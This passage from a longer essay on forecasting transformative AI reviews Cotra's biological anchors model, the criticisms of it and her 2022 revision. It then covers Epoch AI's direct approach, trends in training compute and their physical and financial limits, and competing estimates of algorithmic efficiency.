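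In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that the anchors that require the least and most compute roughly cancel in the weighted average. Cotra's estimates barely change if you keep only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days. The median is therefore less sensitive to the odder anchors, but it depends heavily on two numbers nobody could measure, the brain's computation and the horizon. The probability of an early date depends instead on the weights for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which Cotra set at 5 and 20 percent.

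### Which inputs she measured and which she chose

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the human genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes | Measured |
| Compute per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | Measured, though almost ten times too low |
| Growth of training data with model size | α ≈ 0.8 | Measured on much smaller models |
| Brain computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Thin evidence |
| Computation over evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | Thin evidence |
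| Future price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | Past trends, then judgement |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Thin evidence, then judgement |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Chosen |
| Allowance for less efficient AI designs | 10-fold, or 1,000-fold for the lifetime anchor | Chosen |
| Horizon ranges | 1 second to 32 years | Chosen |
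| Weights of the anchors | 5 to 30 percent | Chosen |

Measurement matters most for the starting point and the near-term trends. The biological anchors are used to set the threshold, which depends almost entirely on thin evidence and the forecaster's choices.

The allowance for less efficient designs looks empirical because Cotra drew on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422*, gives the examples of dialysis machines and kidneys, and solar panels and leaves. He objects that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. A real measure of how good AI designs were in 2020 should have changed as they improved. He describes the allowance as about two and a half orders of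 magnitude, whereas Cotra used one for the computation of a running model, but his objection applies to either number.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic efficiency was the model's least accurate input. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years because researchers can work directly on improving a narrow, well-defined benchmark but cannot yet do the same for transformative AI. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

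Alexander compares her projections with later data from Epoch AI, which John Crox collected in a review. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, rather than the 1.3-fold she projected, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, but her inputs for the years after 2025 imply only 2.1- to 2.6-fold growth. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

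These rates also allow a rough check on the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute. If efficiency tripled each year for five years, Grok 4's training compute in 2025 would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet economic growth has not risen to anywhere near 30 percent, so the lower half of that anchor's distribution now looks wrong. The short-horizon anchor's median is still about a hundred times higher than Grok 4's equivalent compute. This check does not test the medium-horizon anchor, on which the original date mostly depended.

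Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed a related problem in 2022. Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for how long prices and requirements take to halve, so the model was too confident. A range for algorithmic progress that included threefold gains would have put much more probability on early dates. Alexander notes that the model instead gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as those forecasters now consider typical.

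### The debate over the method

The best-known criticism of the report is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk from advanced AI. It is written as a series of imagined conversations, the first with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the amount of computation the brain uses is almost no guide to how much an artificial design needs. The better the designers understand what they are building, the less computation they need, so they may need much less than biology used or vastly more. He doesn't think anyone can know which until they are close to building it. People foresaw nuclear weapons and flying machines, but hardly anyone got the date right until a couple of years beforehand.

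Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's dates were too late because, if existing methods would pay off only around 2050, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander wrote in 2026 that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that progress had been smooth enough to measure in effective compute, much as Cotra assumed. But he thought Yudkowsky was right to expect something sooner than the 2050s, although the faster progress had come from existing methods.

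Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and thought Cotra mostly did too. In his view, the report estimates when developers could build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, without assuming that they will build it that way. He argued that a better method would only bring the date forward, so the estimate works as a rough upper bound, and that such a bound in the middle of this century is useful.

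Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A figure based on biology is an upper bound only if ignorance about how to build AI requires no more extra compute than the forecaster has allowed for. Cotra allowed ten times the brain's compute for running the model, and much more for training, but she had no measurement showing this was enough. The bound therefore rests on her 80 and 90 percent judgements about what would suffice. She argued that simple training methods had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour, and she saw no strong reason to expect them to stop working at larger scales. She also estimated that the models of 2020 should have been a little more capable than bees and less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. This is a very loose test, since nobody knows how to compare a language model's abilities with a mouse's.

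Alexander also revisits a different objection from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that the model is mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. If chips keep improving for long enough, even the computation of all animal evolution becomes affordable, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. Alexander replies that this is only one of many background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date from them.

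Cotra's inputs suggest that nostalgebraist's objection applies much more to her 78 percent estimate for 2100 than to her 8 percent estimate for 2030. Cheaper hardware supplies about a third of the growth in effective compute until 2040, and about half once spending can grow only 3 percent a year. Cotra thought her hardware forecast was the least robust in the report, particularly after 2040. Nostalgebraist also criticised her, almost in passing, for spending so little time on algorithmic progress, and that criticism turned out to be more important.

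People who disagree with the numbers can still find the framework useful. A reviewer of Cotra's announcement compared it to a climate model, which represents the causes of temperature change rather than only extending a graph of past temperatures. Someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck, for instance, can raise the compute requirement and add a forecast for data collection. This flexibility also makes the framework weaker as inductive support for a date. One commenter entered parameters they considered more plausible into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. The same method therefore produced both 2030 and 2050, and the difference came from judgement about the inputs.

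### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15 to 35 percent, and she now gave 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. The biggest reason, in a list she ordered roughly by importance, was a change in what she thought transformative AI would have to do.

In 2020 Cotra imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote human worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because such a system could speed up the development of successors that could then automate science. This lowered the threshold, since automating one field should be easier than automating all of them. It also made short horizons more plausible. Programmers have written huge amounts of code that an AI can learn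 from, and an AI can test much of its own code quickly, so it might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra gave explicit weight to a new possibility, that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, with a horizon of only about one second.

She also changed her view of the trends. Her original projections extended past rates, but profits from early AI products could attract more investment in research, and the products could do some of that research. AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, and deep learning had advanced for two more years without stalling.

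One correction was to a measurable quantity, the amount of compute a dollar bought in 2020. Cotra had underestimated it by a factor of about nine, because newer chips were about 2.5 times better than the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental prices she had assumed, and developers used their chips about 1.5 times more efficiently. At her original growth rates, this correction brings the forecast forward by two or three years, so most of the ten-year revision must have come from the changed definition, the shorter horizons and the other judgements.

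A new scaling law pushed Cotra slightly toward later dates. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla and found that developers should increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power of 0.8. Cotra had fixed the size of the model based on the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. The finding also meant that developers could reach a given level of performance with less compute, which ought to bring AI closer. A commenter found Cotra's conclusion baffling, with some reason. It makes sense only if transformative AI has to be about as large as the brain, which Yudkowsky had disputed.

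### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach," which sets the threshold without biology. It starts from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws describe how this loss falls as training compute rises, toward a floor that no model can get below because human writing is partly unpredictable.

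The gap between a model's loss and this floor measures how much its writing differs, statistically, from human writing. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and works out whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, equal on average to the gap. The length of text that the judge needs is therefore about

tokens needed = ln(odds required) ÷ (loss − floor)

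If the gap is 0.05 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs 4.6 ÷ 0.05, or 92 tokens. A better model has a smaller gap, so the judge needs a longer passage. The argument is that if even an ideal judge couldn't distinguish the model's scientific papers from human scientists' papers, the model could write papers as well as the scientists do. The threshold is the compute at which this happens. It is meant as an upper bound, since an AI might do valuable research without writing exactly like a person.

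This approach rests on a measured scaling law, which is a firmer base than a count of nematodes. But the forecaster still has to choose the length of text that matters, and the compute required depends heavily on that choice. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by about 30 percent, so a passage ten times as long requires about six and a half more orders of magnitude of compute. That increase would take six years if compute grew twelvefold a year, or 15 to 20 years at Cotra's rates.

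Real people are much worse than an ideal judge at spotting a machine, so Barnett and Besiroglu also divide the required length by a factor that they have to estimate. The forecast depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the largest model used to fit it. A model that learns to write perfectly convincing papers might still be unable to make the discoveries in them, because papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discarded ideas that led to the results.

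## The record of training compute

Cotra's anchors and the direct approach both set a threshold in FLOP, so the dates they give depend on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI keeps the main record of training compute, a database of more than 3,700 models dating back to 1950. Developers often don't publish a model's training compute, and in those cases Epoch AI estimates it.

### How to estimate a training run

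Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the methods. If the developer has disclosed the hardware, the calculation is

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is usually 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilisation, that makes

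2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format, which affects the chip's speed.

If the developer has published the size of the model and the amount of data, it is better to count operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, multiplying these 6 operations by 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The first estimate is too high mainly because it includes the parameters in the model's word lookup tables, which take almost no arithmetic to use.

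When a company publishes little about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates can't also be used as evidence that compute raises benchmark scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

The 90 percent intervals range from a factor of 3 in either direction for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative estimates. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. A 31-fold error amounts to about two years of growth at the recent rate. Fitting a trend to many models partly cancels the errors in individual estimates, but not if all the estimates drift in the same direction. That is a bigger worry now that Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025.

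### How fast it has grown

The current estimate is that training compute for the five largest language models at any time has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of fourfold to sixfold. In 2022, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many models and several definitions of the frontier.

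| Models included | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at the time | From 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with them | From 2018 | 3.3-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

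The two AlphaGo systems used most of their compute to simulate games of Go, and their training runs were so large for their time that including them makes later growth look slower. Whether to include them matters over long periods, because six years of growth at 5-fold a year leads to training runs twelve times larger than six years at 3.3-fold.

Epoch AI also checked how well the trend would have predicted later models. Data available in June 2020 gave growth rates of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP at those rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the prediction succeeded, though the range is wide and the GPT-4 estimate is uncertain.

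Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 40 percent of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs, and the rest from faster chips.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish first. Epoch AI expects the limit to be about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and the other two rates stay the same, training compute will grow only 2.4-fold a year. To avoid this slowdown, developers would have to add chips much faster than before.

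### What the series leaves out

The models with the most training compute are no longer reliably the best. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year.

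The main reason was a change in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more compute on that earlier stage, called pretraining. From September 2024 they had much better methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that used to take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. A forecaster who looked only at total training compute would have missed this improvement. Developers also can't repeat it indefinitely, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total.

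Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that a model gains as much from 100 times more compute when answering as from 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to come from letting models reason for longer. The compute for that reasoning is used each time someone runs the model, so records of training compute don't include it. It is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

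The series also leaves out compute used for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of the research compute budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. If algorithms improve through experiments, the total research compute budget may be a better guide to progress than the largest run.

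### Physical limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow. Chip numbers are in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was then standard.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
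| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because data has to pass through a network's layers in order, and larger models need more of these steps. Beyond a certain point, adding chips doesn't make a run finish sooner.

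Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts.

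Power has kept up so far. The record power draw for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt, so at this pace one would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, as the largest known site by computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, the whole site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. The 2030 run would be forty times larger than that. However, Epoch AI expects construction times to slow growth. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but sites that need more than a gigawatt usually take years.

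Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the same two identified in the 2024 study. Total supply still looks sufficient. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the total to nearly 800 million by the end of 2029.

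Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had 15 to 20 percent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can't grow faster than total supply.

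The known runs are still well below the other two limits, data and latency. Even the low estimate for data would allow a run 120 times larger than Grok 4's, and the low estimate for latency would allow one 6,000 times larger. The data limit is more disputed. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will run out around the end of the decade, when compute growth will also slow to between a third and a quarter of its current pace. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text, but it requires large numbers of suitable problems, which developers have to build.

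### Who will pay for it

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up to the 2024 study, lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. Spending was still rising quickly in the autumn of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their full-year plans total $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late, not because it wanted less.

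For the following years, the European Central Bank cites forecasts that the largest US technology companies will spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). That is too little to sustain the trend. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. Doubling the 2026 figure each year until 2030 would add up to about $23 trillion.

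Investors have also started to doubt the existing plans. In early November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Later that month the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher interprets this as doubt about how companies finance AI rather than about the technology. Most of the big US cloud companies now spend more cash than they bring in, and they borrow to cover the gap while interest rates are high.

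*Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that bonds have fallen along with shares since October, with data-centre debt hit hardest, because investors doubt that returns will come soon enough. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) warns of wider damage. None of this shows up in the compute series yet. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a funding squeeze in late 2026 might not noticeably reduce the largest training runs until 2028.

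Even with willing lenders, the cost of a run eventually becomes a problem for the whole economy. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year from there and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the recent rate. The cost then grows 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7-fold, a year. US output is about $33 trillion, of which 1 percent is $330 billion. Ignoring growth in the economy, the time until a single run costs that much is

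ln(330 ÷ 0.5) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 1.49) ≈ 6.6 years

This would happen in early 2032. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, it would happen in early 2030, and with fivefold growth in compute, in late 2030. Doubling the starting cost brings the date forward by only about eight months.

This calculation is generous because it includes only the cost of using the chips for the duration of a run, although the whole data centre has to be paid for first. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion. A 100-day run there would cost around $2.4 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP, about a fourteenth of the site's cost. If that ratio holds, the data centre for a single run would cost 1 percent of US output by about 2029.

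### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute grew more slowly. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore delays progress twice. Since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

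growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

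They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens after growth slows.

The result depends most on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If AI takes over much of the research by 2028, the delay is likely to be shorter, and there may be none.

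The compute record is good evidence that developers have steadily increased training compute, by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, but it does not show how much would be enough. If fourfold growth continued until a run cost 1 percent of US output, that run would use about 4.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly half the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor and less than a six-thousandth of the median for her medium-horizon anchor. Those medians assume 2020 methods, so whether the run would exceed either one depends on how much more efficient algorithms have become.

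## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers must know how many FLOP an older method would have needed to match a newer one's result. Hardly anyone will spend large sums training an outdated design, so researchers estimate the number, either by fitting a formula to published models from different years or by retraining old and new designs at a small scale and extrapolating.

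### Fitting a formula to published models

The earliest estimates were for image recognition. The OpenAI experiments that Cotra relied on implied that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model and estimated a halving time of nine months, or a 2.5-fold gain a year, with an 80 percent interval of 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* adjusts that rate by a "domain transfer multiplier" before applying it to transformative AI, because progress in other kinds of AI might be faster or slower. The multiplier is a judgement, as was Cotra's decision to use a halving time longer than 16 months.

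Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the statistical approach on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for pretraining loss, but let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(aY))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and Y the number of years since a base year. The other letters are fitted constants. If a and b were zero, a 2023 model would be no better than a 2012 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the rates a and b add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

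Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten versions that predicted best gave a similar median when pooled, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to yearly efficiency gains of 256-fold to 1.6-fold. The range is wide partly because developers tended to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

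The trend implies that 2023 methods needed about 22,000 times less compute than 2014 methods, but the data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues also warned that recent methods might do little for small models.

Their formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could distort the result. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, some of the benefit of their methods is attributed to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods instead let developers train on less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

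Some evidence suggests that the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass correction makes progress nine times slower, so the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months. He adds that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, a lead author of the original paper, later wrote for Epoch AI that Whitfill's argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

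### Gains that depend on scale

Retraining old designs avoids the selection problem, because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for language before Transformers. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

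Since this was far below 22,000, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters respectively. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from needing 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance to needing 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the compute used for notable models in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

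A gain like this is called scale-dependent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that helps small models very little and large ones a lot. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helps models of every size.

Gundlach and colleagues found two changes with large efficiency gains that depend on scale: the Transformer, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. They estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, and the other changes they counted 2.6-fold combined. The total gain is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total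 gain may be as low as 20-fold.

According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates their curve by about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since developers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and have put little comparable work into LSTMs. Still, the two changes account for most of the total even if the difference between the curves' slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller.

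In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach studies progress in small models using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. He estimates that, with data and model size fixed, efficiency has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. This may be slightly too high, because some of the winning tricks probably don't work in larger models.

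### Better data or better models

The speedrun keeps the data fixed, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both the data and the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones drew on the whole web, with classifiers trained to pick the most useful text. Since loss isn't comparable across datasets, Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

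Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold reduction over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn from much more text, but strict filtering would leave so little that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality. Many improvements to models also mainly kept large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow, and that benefit would mostly not show up in a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

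Gundlach questions how much of the data gain comes from better text. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text many times, and he thinks they could have trained the model much more efficiently on a larger dataset of the same quality. He suspects that quality alone accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain.

The source of the gains affects how long they can last, because developers can only filter a fixed supply of text so much. If AI-written text is a poor substitute for new human text, Patel and Han expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall. They did not test this and have no particular reason to think it will happen.

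### Higher estimates from benchmarks and prices

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that

score = σ(slope × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Overlapping results link the benchmarks, so the scale can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI uses this method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The main analysis implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other analyses in the paper give 10-fold and 20-fold.

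*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. For each level, Scher draws a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Along the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. He expects it to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Such lines can depend on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would fall 5¹²-fold a year, or about 240 million-fold.

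Other estimates track the price of running a model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

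Prices therefore reflect competition and cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by another team that includes Gundlach, tries to isolate the effect of algorithms by using only open models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year, according to Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). This is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, although theirs measures the compute needed to train models rather than the cost of using them.

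| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | Small models with the same data and loss | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models with the same benchmark score | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Old and new designs, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Published models with the same loss | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Published models with the same ability across benchmarks | 6-fold |
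| Roodman and Bye | Price of the same benchmark score | 13-fold |
| MIRI | Training compute for a performance level already reached | 16-fold |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves out post-training, while recent benchmark scores include its benefits. Anson Ho and a co-author estimate that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train for the tests, even if performance on real work doesn't improve as much.

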